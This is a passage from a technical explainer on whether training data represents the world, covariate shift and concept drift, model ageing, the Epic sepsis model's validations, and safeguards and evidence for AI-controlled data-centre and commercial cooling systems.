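Ecologists plot the number of species they have found against the effort spent looking, and stop when the curve flattens. The robot's makers could do the same with kinds of mess. If the last 2,000 photographs added no new kind, the next 2,000 probably won't add many either. But the curve will also flatten if every photograph comes from the same building, so a flat curve shows only that the team is unlikely to find much more in the places where it has already looked.

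### Can anyone prove that data is representative?

Delseny and colleagues conclude that representativeness is "at the very least uncertain or in some cases even impossible". To show that a sample matches a population, a team has to know how the population is distributed, and often nobody does. With records of age and blood pressure, the team can at least compare each column with other sources. Photographs have no such columns, and no camera captures everything about a moving scene. Delseny and colleagues give image recognition in an open environment as an impossible case.

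How hard it is to check whether training images reflect the current world depends on the kind of image. Delseny and colleagues discuss a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and were taken by a carefully calibrated process. They differ mainly because of a few factors, such as the patient's age, body size and genetics and whether she has cancer. A team can list these factors and check its sample against them, but nobody could write such a list for street video.

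They also discuss several ways to manage the problem. A team can narrow the operating conditions. Sampling every street may be impractical, but sampling one bus route in daylight may be feasible. The vehicle would then be less useful, and the team would have to keep it on that route. The team can also compare each new input with the training data and raise a warning when they differ. This can reveal particular gaps in the data, but it can't establish that the data was representative.

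A third proposal, which divided the group, is to require only the test data to be representative, on the grounds that test results show whether a model is good enough. Opponents replied that teams would discover weak training data late, when it is expensive to fix, and would lose one level of checking. The original difficulty also remains, because someone still has to show that the test data is representative.

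The last reply is to accept that the data will have gaps and protect the whole system against them with monitoring, backup components and ways to recover from errors. A robot with a bumper that stops it on contact doesn't need training data that covers every possible obstacle. This is probably the best of the four replies, because it can work even when nobody suspected the gap. But it requires something that can detect the harm in time, as the bumper does, and nothing comparable exists for a wrong diagnosis.

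Checking is still useful even though a team may never prove that its data is representative, because finding a single missing condition is enough to rule that out.

### Two ways the world can change

Let $x$ be an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ the correct answer. The probability of meeting the two together has two parts:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first part, $p(x)$, describes how often each input occurs. The second, $p(y\mid x)$, describes the relation between an input and its correct answer. Researchers call a change in $p(x)$ alone covariate shift and a change in $p(y\mid x)$ concept drift, though some use "concept drift" for any change in the data.

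Suppose the robot misjudges 2% of floors by day and 12% at night, and 10% of its work is at night. Then the company moves more cleaning to the evening, and the night share rises to 30%. The total error before and after is:

$$0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 12\%=3\%\qquad\qquad 0.7\times 2\%+0.3\times 12\%=5\%$$

The robot performs as well as before in both kinds of light. Its total error rose because it now works more often in the light where it has always performed badly.

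The relation between photographs and correct answers would change if, for example, the company decided that water marks, which it used to tolerate, now count as dirt. The floors would look the same as before, but the correct answer for some of them would be different. If 4% of photographs show water marks and the robot used to classify all of those correctly as clean, its error rate would immediately rise from 3% to 7%.

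### Measuring a change in the inputs

Teams often summarise a change in inputs with the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. They divide the inputs into groups and compare each group's share in the training data, $q_i$, with its share now, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the robot's case the day share fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and the night share rose from 0.1 to 0.3:

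$$(0.7-0.9)\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9}+(0.3-0.1)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx 0.05+0.22=0.27$$

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change, so this shift would set off an alarm.

However, the rule does not take errors into account. If the night share had risen only to 20%, the index would be about 0.08, which counts as little change, although the robot's error would have risen from 3% to 4%. If night work instead fell from 30% to 10%, the index would again be 0.27, even though the robot's error would fall. Small samples also cause false alarms. With ten equal groups and only 100 new cases, the index averages about 0.09 by chance when nothing has changed.

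A team that knows its error rate in each group can set a better threshold. The robot's total error rate is 2% plus a tenth of the share of work done at night, so a company that can tolerate 4% should act when night work reaches 20%, regardless of the index's value.

With the water marks, the index is exactly zero. The photographs are the same as before, so no calculation based on them alone could reveal the change. The team has to obtain new correct answers and compare them with the robot's.

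### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

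They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

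Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said this amounted to predicting sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study.

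So a team could have made the same mistake even with recent data on every kind of patient. The records accurately showed when doctors acted, which is not the same as when patients fell ill. Like using cost as a proxy for medical need, this is a fault in the target as much as in the data.

The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the lowest result was slightly worse than chance.

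Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can adjust it with records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The old version ran silently in the background for comparison. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site:

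| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds are the most useful row for anyone who plans to install the model. Michigan had to set its alerts at 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before the model could produce a reliable score.

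When an outcome becomes rarer and nothing else changes, which researchers call label shift, a larger share of a model's alerts are false. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and about 17% of those without it. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of visits, so about 13% of flagged patients had it. If sepsis became half as common, that share would fall to about 7%, even though the model would be just as good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

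Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They ran it silently on 198,494 visits, so its scores could not influence anyone's treatment. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The difference comes entirely from the definition, because the patients and scores were the same in all three calculations. The population stability index between them would therefore be zero.

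The AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 for the sepsis definition used to train the hospitals' model when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis. The second version therefore seems to be a real improvement, but part of its apparent accuracy still comes from signs that doctors already suspect sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance during the study, which is mildly reassuring. But the study ran only from March to August 2024, and the training data came from January to May 2023. Neither period includes autumn, so a problem that appears only then would have been absent from the training data and missed by the study.

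Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how models age in general. They used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays, 11 on share prices, 4 on waiting times in hospital departments and 2 on the weather. They left out datasets with abrupt changes. They trained four standard types of model on each of the 32 datasets and kept only the combinations of model and dataset that predicted well at first.

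They then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, a model learned from one year of data and made predictions for a later period, with both dates chosen at random. Vela and colleagues divided its error in the later period by its error at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

Here MSE is the average squared error, $t_0$ is the date of deployment, and $dT$ is the model's age. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

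Performance declined as the models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, so a team that tracked only the average would have missed the problem.

Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data alone can neither explain nor predict ageing. Their best evidence is a dataset on which a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. This gives teams a good reason to monitor a model's errors as well as its inputs. The 91% figure needs care because it counts how many combinations got worse but doesn't measure how much worse they got. Some of the failures probably happened because one of the four types of model, the random forest, averages past values and so can't predict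 a share price higher than any in its training year.

Testing on a random sample can hide the fact that training data is out of date. If a team mixes several years of records and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the training and test records come from the same months. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for finding shifts in data, warns that such splits can overestimate robustness. Training on older records and testing on newer ones is closer to real use.

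A single test period might still happen to be easy or hard, so *Drift Happens* (2026) trains models on data up to many different dates and tests each on every later period. It then averages the results that have the same gap between training and testing, which gives a "forgetting curve" for each type of model. It ranks models separately by how well they do on future data and by how fast their performance declines.

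Ranking methods by how little they decline can give a different order from ranking them by worst-case performance. In one medical comparison in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), the method that declined least over eight years, by 1.77%, also had the lowest worst-case AUC, at 0.731. A model that performs poorly at the start has less room to decline, so a small decline alone doesn't show that a model is good.

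Language models also go out of date. A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date, so the model may describe a repealed law or a withdrawn drug as current. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and finds that the gap between them widens over time. It reports that the problem affects even large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Those two are now old, but newer models' training data also has a cutoff date. A search tool can supply recent facts if the model uses it. The risk is greatest when a fact has changed and the question contains no sign of the change.

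An AI agent can also get worse without any change in the model or the world. Agents that work for weeks keep notes, which they summarise and revise. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that reliability can decline as this memory drifts, even when the model's parameters stay fixed. The decline is hard to notice because the agent's replies may remain well written. A team should test such an agent with the memory it has built up in use, because a fresh copy would not show the decline.

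### Reweighting and targeted collection

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team can correct for it without new data by giving each old example a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old one. For the robot, a day photograph gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a night photograph gets 0.3/0.1, or 3. Suppose the old test set had 900 day photographs with 18 errors and 100 night photographs with 12 errors. The weighted number of errors is

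$$18\times 0.78+12\times 3\approx 50$$

out of 1,000, or 5%, which is the true error after the change. The same weights can go into the training formula, so that mistakes at night count for more.

The estimate is imprecise because twelve errors in 100 night photographs are compatible with a true night error rate of about 6% to 20%, so the robot's total error could be about 3% to 7%. Reweighting can't help with a group that has no examples, because there is nothing to multiply, and it gives the wrong answer if the relation has changed.

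The team can fill such gaps with targeted collection, such as photographing more floors at night or staging the broken glass. The National Academies also suggest simulation and generative models as sources of training data, though these have the same limits as any simulator. The main limit of targeted collection is that the team has to know what is missing. The National Academies call this a key difficulty in open environments, where it is hard to anticipate how something new might appear.

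A team can also train for the worst mix of conditions, much as Varshney recommended for medical models. The robot's worst case is a 12% error rate, which would occur if all its work moved to the night. The National Academies share Varshney's concern that training this way can make a model perform poorly, and recommend research into combining robustness with adaptation during use.

### Monitoring when the right answers come late

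A team can detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers only from new correct answers, which can take anywhere from seconds to years to arrive. The National Academies point out that a self-driving car can observe where a pedestrian went within a few seconds of predicting it. A hospital may need days to establish whether a patient had sepsis. A lender that predicts whether someone will repay a five-year loan may wait years to find out, and the world may have changed again by then.

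Even when each answer comes quickly, a team needs time to collect enough of them to detect a change. Suppose the robot's error rate has risen from 3% to 5%, and a person checks ten random photographs a day. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 540 checked photographs, or nearly eight weeks of checking, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 50 photographs a day, it would need about 11 days. The amount of checking should therefore depend on how much harm the robot could do in the meantime.

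While teams wait for correct answers, they can watch signals that don't depend on them, such as the mix of inputs, the number of alerts per day or how often people overrule the system. A sudden jump in any of these is a reason to check some cases by hand immediately. Even if all of them stay steady, the relation between inputs and correct answers may have changed.

### Retraining

Retraining on recent data is the obvious cure for ageing, and the team has to decide how often to do it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the decision as a trade-off between reliability and the cost of stepping in. In a simple case the best interval is easy to calculate. Suppose that every month of a model's age adds $200 a month to the cost of its errors, and that retraining costs $10,000. If the team retrains every $T$ months, its average monthly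 cost is

$$100\,T+\frac{10{,}000}{T}$$

This is lowest at ten months, where the cost is $2,000 a month. Retraining every five months or every twenty would cost $2,500.

The calculation assumes that performance declines steadily, but Vela and colleagues found models that failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. With a fixed retraining schedule, such a model could stay in use for months after it failed. *dashi* therefore recommends both regular retraining and a threshold on the trend in performance, so that maintenance starts before the model becomes unsafe.

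More recent data is not always better. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, a model trained only on the target year's patients had the largest early decline of the models compared at Duke, one of the two sites, at 11.5% in two years. One year of data contains fewer patients than ten, and probably more patterns specific to that year. It may also leave out rare conditions, which brings back the coverage problem.

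Retraining can also change how a model uses its inputs. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times at different dates, the average age of the waiting patients sometimes raised its predictions, sometimes lowered them and sometimes made no difference. A hospital that had checked the first version for fairness would have to check each later version too.

### When a model's decisions change its data

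Once a system is in use, new data partly shows the effects of the system's own decisions, so a team that retrains on that data can't assume it shows the world as it is.

Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have a certain warning sign, and 200 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. A model learns this and flags all 1,000 for early treatment. Doctors treat them, which prevents half of the deteriorations, so the new records show only 100. A model retrained on these records learns that the sign is half as dangerous as it is without early treatment. If the patients' scores now fall below the alert threshold, doctors stop treating them early, and the rate of deterioration returns to 200 in every 1,000.

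Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, but give two reasons to think the effect was small: the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new model arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Those reasons make a large new effect less likely, but the old alerts may have shaped the records for years.

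Sometimes a decision prevents a team from ever learning the correct answer. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its next model learns only from the applicants the last model approved. If the last model wrongly rejected some group of applicants, the new data contains no evidence of the mistake.

A team can reduce these effects by planning for them before launch. It can first run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, to collect data that the model's scores could not influence. It can record what people did in response to each prediction, so that a later model can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom treatment saved. A bank can approve a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and see who repays. This is a form of exploration, so it also needs a limit on losses. A hospital can't withhold alerts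 so freely. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for their patients.

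## What do full answers look like for a working industrial system?

Data-centre cooling is a good case for answering all three of Google's questions in full, because operators can go back to their old controller for a day and measure how much electricity the plant uses. A hospital can't freely switch off its sepsis alerts to make a similar comparison. A data centre is a building full of servers, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Too little cooling slows or damages the servers, while too much wastes electricity.

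A written answer needs a falsifiable claim, the evidence for it, a limit the system must not cross, and an event after which the team must ask the question again. A "yes" alone is little use to the next engineer who has to run the system.

### Google's 2018 control system

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to apply by hand. The operators learned some new techniques from it but found applying the settings tiresome. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which directly controls the cooling in several Google data centres.

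Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The system discards actions it isn't confident about. It then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use from the remaining ones that satisfy the safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. A local control system checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

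Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions the system has low confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, and against local constraints on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program in contact with the physical plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
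| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if AI control violates a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control is off |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI or leave AI control at any time |

Google's white paper covers this system's safeguards in Box 8, separately from the three questions in Box 7. The first two mechanisms in the table can stop a bad action before it happens, but automatic failover starts only after a violation. That delay is acceptable if the plant responds slowly enough for the backup to take over before anything overheats. The two layers of verification give less protection against a faulty thermometer if both rely on its readings.

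DeepMind and Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't say how much the narrow range reduced the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) simulates the cooling at the Frontier supercomputer and gives some idea of the effect of one kind of limit. The best settings saved 30.1% of the energy, and limiting how fast the equipment could change reduced this only to 27.8%. However, Frontier's pumps were moving 2.9 times the minimum safe flow of water, so large savings were available even under cautious control.

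The 2018 system was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% more efficient nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to extra training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples in September 2017 to over 80 million in July 2018. That is plausible, but weather, repairs or software fixes could account for part of the rise because the baseline is the plants' own past performance. Their graph is also labelled "trailing twelve-month AI performance", which is hard to reconcile with nine months of autonomous control.

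The 30% saving applies only to cooling. Jadhav and Liu put cooling at 30% to 40% of a data centre's electricity use, so a 30% saving there would cut the total by 9% to 12%. The cut at Google was probably smaller, because its data centres were already very efficient.

### Is lower energy use the right objective?

Energy use is much closer to what the operator wants than most objectives are, because a meter measures it directly. Gamble and Gao's system minimises predicted energy use, but they report its success in kilowatts per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. This ratio can improve while total energy use rises. A plant that supplies 1,000 tons at 0.6 kilowatts per ton uses 600 kilowatts. If a controller supplied 1,300 tons at 0.5 kilowatts per ton, the reported efficiency would improve by 17%, but the plant would use 650 kilowatts. Nothing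 suggests that this happened at Google, but an operator should still track the total as well as the ratio.

Another Google team shows how far a score can drift from the money it stands for. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a separate system that controls air on the server floor. It adjusts the fan speed and water valve of each air-handling unit every 30 seconds, to keep temperature and air pressure near their targets. Its objective adds two kinds of penalty:

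$$\sum q_s\,(x_s-x_s^{*})^2+\sum r_c\,(u_c-u_c^{\min})^2$$

Here $x_s$ is a temperature or pressure and $x_s^{*}$ its target, $u_c$ is a fan or valve setting and $u_c^{\min}$ its minimum, and $q_s$ and $r_c$ are weights. The controller minimises the sum over a short predicted future, applies only the first step, and then recalculates.

The squared terms make the arithmetic convenient but exaggerate some savings. If a fan runs at 10 points above its minimum instead of 20, its penalty falls by 75%, while an electricity bill proportional to that excess would fall by only half.

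With the same type of temperature target as the existing controllers, the new controller cut the fan and water part of the score from 142.2 to 116.7, or 18%, but saved only 6% in dollars. A version that directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers saved about 9%. Jadhav and Liu cite the work as a "17.9% cost reduction", but that is the change in the score. A buyer who relied on that figure would expect about three times the 6% dollar saving.

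An energy objective can also leave out water. Many plants cool water by letting some of it evaporate in towers, so a controller could save electricity but use more water by working the towers harder. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, coded 28 studies of data-centre control and found that none accounted for water withdrawal, which is the water a site takes from its surroundings. They used a single coder and worked from abstracts, so they may have missed some that did. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) treats both energy and water efficiency as possible rewards. Lazic and colleagues count the water that flows through the air-handling units, which is different from withdrawal.

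Wear on equipment is the other obvious omission. Lazic and colleagues limit how fast fans and valves can move, because large jumps may degrade them over time. This is probably easier than estimating the dollar cost of each jump.

### Three hours of random settings

Lazic and colleagues' controller started with a model that predicted no change in temperature or pressure, whatever the fans and valves did. It learned their effects by trying random settings for three hours. Each setting followed this rule:

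$$u_{t+1}=\max\{u_{\min},\ \min\{u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t\}\},\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

At every step, the program adds a random amount $v_t$, no larger than $\Delta$ in either direction, to the current setting, then clips the result to a safe range. Suppose a fan may run between 30% and 80% of full speed and may change by at most 5 percentage points per step. If it is at 78% and the random change is +4, the program sets it to 80% rather than 82%. At 30 seconds per step, three hours gives 360 steps. Configuring the cooling of a new server floor by existing methods typically takes weeks.

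The team based the safe ranges on past operation. For a site with no past data, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. Like other fixed limits on actions, the rule can't guarantee safe results, because fans that each stay within their normal range can together reach a combination nobody has tried. In the published NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), a reviewer asked whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration, which would be the natural second safeguard.

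Lazic and colleagues describe the exploration as safe but give no count of violations. They do report that during about a day of later, normal control, temperature and pressure were both within narrow bands around their targets in 86% of the data. This figure measures precision more than safety, because the temperature band extended only 0.25 °C either side of the target, and a reading outside it could be harmlessly cool.

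### A filter and a fallback in two commercial facilities

The best-documented trials come from outside data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two facilities, run with Trane, a maker of building-management systems. One was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned system, BCOOLER, chose settings for the water-chilling plants. It saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other, compared with Trane's existing rule-based controller.

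The comparison is stronger than the one for Google's data centres. BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every switch, so that conditions left by one controller would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Trane's controller had also been tuned before the trials, so the saving over an average plant would probably be larger.

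The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and demand was high. Savings over a full year could therefore be lower, especially in a hot climate.

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. A program can check an action constraint, such as a minimum temperature setting, before it sends a command. To check a limit on future readings, it has to predict them. BCOOLER used ten neural networks trained on the same data from different starting points, and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For a reading that must stay at or below $u$, it kept an action $a$ only if

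$$\mu(a)+\sigma(a)\le u$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma(a)$ its standard deviation. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives 44.7, so the action stays on the list. With a standard deviation of 1.0 the total is 45.2, and BCOOLER rejects the action.

With a margin of one standard deviation, an action right at the boundary would break the limit about 16% of the time, if prediction errors followed a bell curve and the networks' disagreement measured them accurately. Luo and colleagues could accept this because small violations of the sensor limits were tolerable. BCOOLER considered up to 100,000 candidate actions and usually took the one with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, it experimented by favouring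 a promising action with uncertain predictions, though the action still had to pass the filter.

Trane's old controller was the fallback. BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The old controller resumed control automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or had no acceptable action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand.

BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both violated some limits, partly because the limits were too tight. Sometimes the constraints conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no allowed action. The researchers and Trane relaxed several constraints during the project, which was reasonable because the old controller had been safely taking actions that the written limits ruled out. But a team that loosens a limit after a system has broken it should record who agreed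 and why. Otherwise, the team will gradually end up adjusting the limit to allow whatever the system does.

### Learning without live experiments

In data centres, two later projects avoided live exploration. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on recorded data and then used it to run the air-cooling units of a working data centre. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations in 2,000 hours of experiments. This is the clearest constraint record of the group, but 2,000 hours is only 83 days. If violations occur independently, seeing none in that time is still compatible with a rate of up to about 13 a year, at 95% confidence.

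Meta trained its controller in a simulator because a policy learned online might breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. Meta also simulated conditions that its data centres could face but had not yet experienced.

It is less clear whether Google's 2018 system experiments at all. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the BCOOLER trials as field evidence for reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data centres. He wants a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which a program forecasts the result of each action and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. This makes it more likely that Google's 2018 system used reinforcement learning,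 but it doesn't describe how that system worked.

The label matters less for safety than whether the system ever takes an action to learn from it. Gamble and Gao describe only the opposite, the removal of uncertain actions. The system still surprised its operators, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual. Google's question about the exploration space covers unexpected solutions as well as experiments, so it applies under either label.

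### When a week of data is worth less than three hours

Lazic and colleagues also trained their model on a week of records from the old controllers. This was 56 times as much data as the three hours of random settings, but it produced a worse controller. Readings were in the target bands for 77% of the data, compared with 86% for the controller trained on random settings, and the average cost within those bands was about 7% higher.

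The old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the water entering it, so a model trained on their records could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning what the valve does. The records were accurate, but they only covered the plant as the old controllers ran it, and the new controller was about to run it differently.

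Luo and colleagues had the same problem. Their first models often ignored the proposed action and predicted everything from current conditions. These models were accurate on the old records, where the actions hardly varied, but useless for choosing between actions.

They caught the fault with a set of small tests. At one site, running two chillers used more energy than running one when demand was around 200 tons, but less when it was around 800 tons. A test could take a real moment of low demand with two chillers running, change the number to one, and check that the model predicted lower energy use. The combined result of tests on dozens of such relationships became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

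The team also made each prediction depend on a smaller, hand-picked set of inputs. The models still didn't learn how the number of water pumps affected energy use, so the team trained them only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, discarding about ten times as much data as they kept.

Recent data also becomes outdated. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and minerals build up, then recover immediately after cleaning. Sensors drift, and their readings jump after recalibration. BCOOLER retrained daily on all the data it had collected, which helped it follow slow changes. Lazic and colleagues did not address drift, but noted that a long-running system might need further exploration. Zhan and colleagues add that server loads keep changing and that servers in different places heat the room differently.

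One of BCOOLER's discoveries shows why somebody has to check the sensors. The water in the main pipe had an upper limit of 45 °F, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. This was the right response if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if that sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm and every automatic check would still have passed. A separate thermometer would show which sensor was accurate.

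At the first facility, Luo and colleagues found missing data, impossible values, stuck sensors and mismatched units. They turned these problems into a checklist for the second facility, where the data review went much faster.

### The answers in writing

Answers for Google's 2018 system, based on the published facts, could look like this. Google hasn't published a water limit or a list of events that would reopen the questions, so those entries are proposals.

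| | Objective function | Exploration space | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Minimising predicted energy use lowers the plant's real energy use and keeps servers cool enough | Every action stays within limits set by the operators | The data covers the weather, server loads and equipment that the system now meets |
| Evidence | About 30% better efficiency than the historical baseline after nine months | Two separate checks on each action, but no published count of violations | More than 80 million examples, but no published breakdown by season, load or site |
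| Limit | The operators' temperature limits, and a yearly cap on water use | Any violation returns the plant to a neutral state | No AI control in conditions where the system's confidence is low |
| Ask again when | The site's water supply becomes scarce, or energy prices start to vary by the hour | Operators widen the range or give the system new equipment to control | Someone recalibrates a sensor, services a chiller or installs a new type of server |

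The first answer is the strongest, though an outsider would want to see total energy and water use before accepting it. Google could supply both from its meters. The second depends on logs that only Google has. The third is the weakest, because 80 million examples could all come from similar days. Nine months is also too short to include every season, although the records from before autonomous control may cover the missing ones.

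The last row lists specific events so that people know when to act. "When conditions change" would be correct but useless, since conditions change every day. Recalibrating a sensor usually produces a work order, and the operator can add a line to the form that sends a copy to the team responsible for the model.

### What outsiders haven't checked

The people who built or installed these systems also reported the savings. The papers by Lazic and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues were peer reviewed, but peer reviewers don't inspect the meters. Trane's part in the BCOOLER trials gives some reassurance because its own controller performed worse, though Trane was also a partner in the project.

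| System | What it controls | Reported saving | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling in several Google data centres | About 30%, per ton of cooling | 9 months |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | 6% to 9%, in dollars | About 1 day per version |
| Luo and colleagues | Chilled-water plants at two commercial facilities | 9% and 13%, in energy | 3 months per site |
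| Zhan and colleagues | Air-cooling units in one data centre | 14% to 21%, in energy | 2,000 hours |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the equipment, baselines and units differ. Lazic and colleagues compared one day of their controller with a week of the old one, during which the water entering the units was colder on average. To allow for this, they grouped the data by water temperature and server load. The old controller was cheaper when both were low.

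Nobody has published a long-term record of every violation, failover and human override for any of the four systems, so outsiders can't tell whether a fallback was never needed or was needed every week. It is also unclear how much each safeguard contributes. Luo and colleagues couldn't test their safeguards one at a time because the weather and the plant kept changing and each comparison would have taken too long.

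Live use also seems less common than the number of papers suggests. Of the 28 control studies Ullah and colleagues examined, 18 tested only in simulation and 5 reached physical hardware or a production site.

### Why cooling is an easier case than most

A cooling plant gives quick and fairly clear feedback. BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes and received a reading of the energy used over the next fifteen. A team that predicts sepsis may wait days to learn whether a patient had it, and by then doctors have usually changed the outcome. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost had no measurement of medical need.

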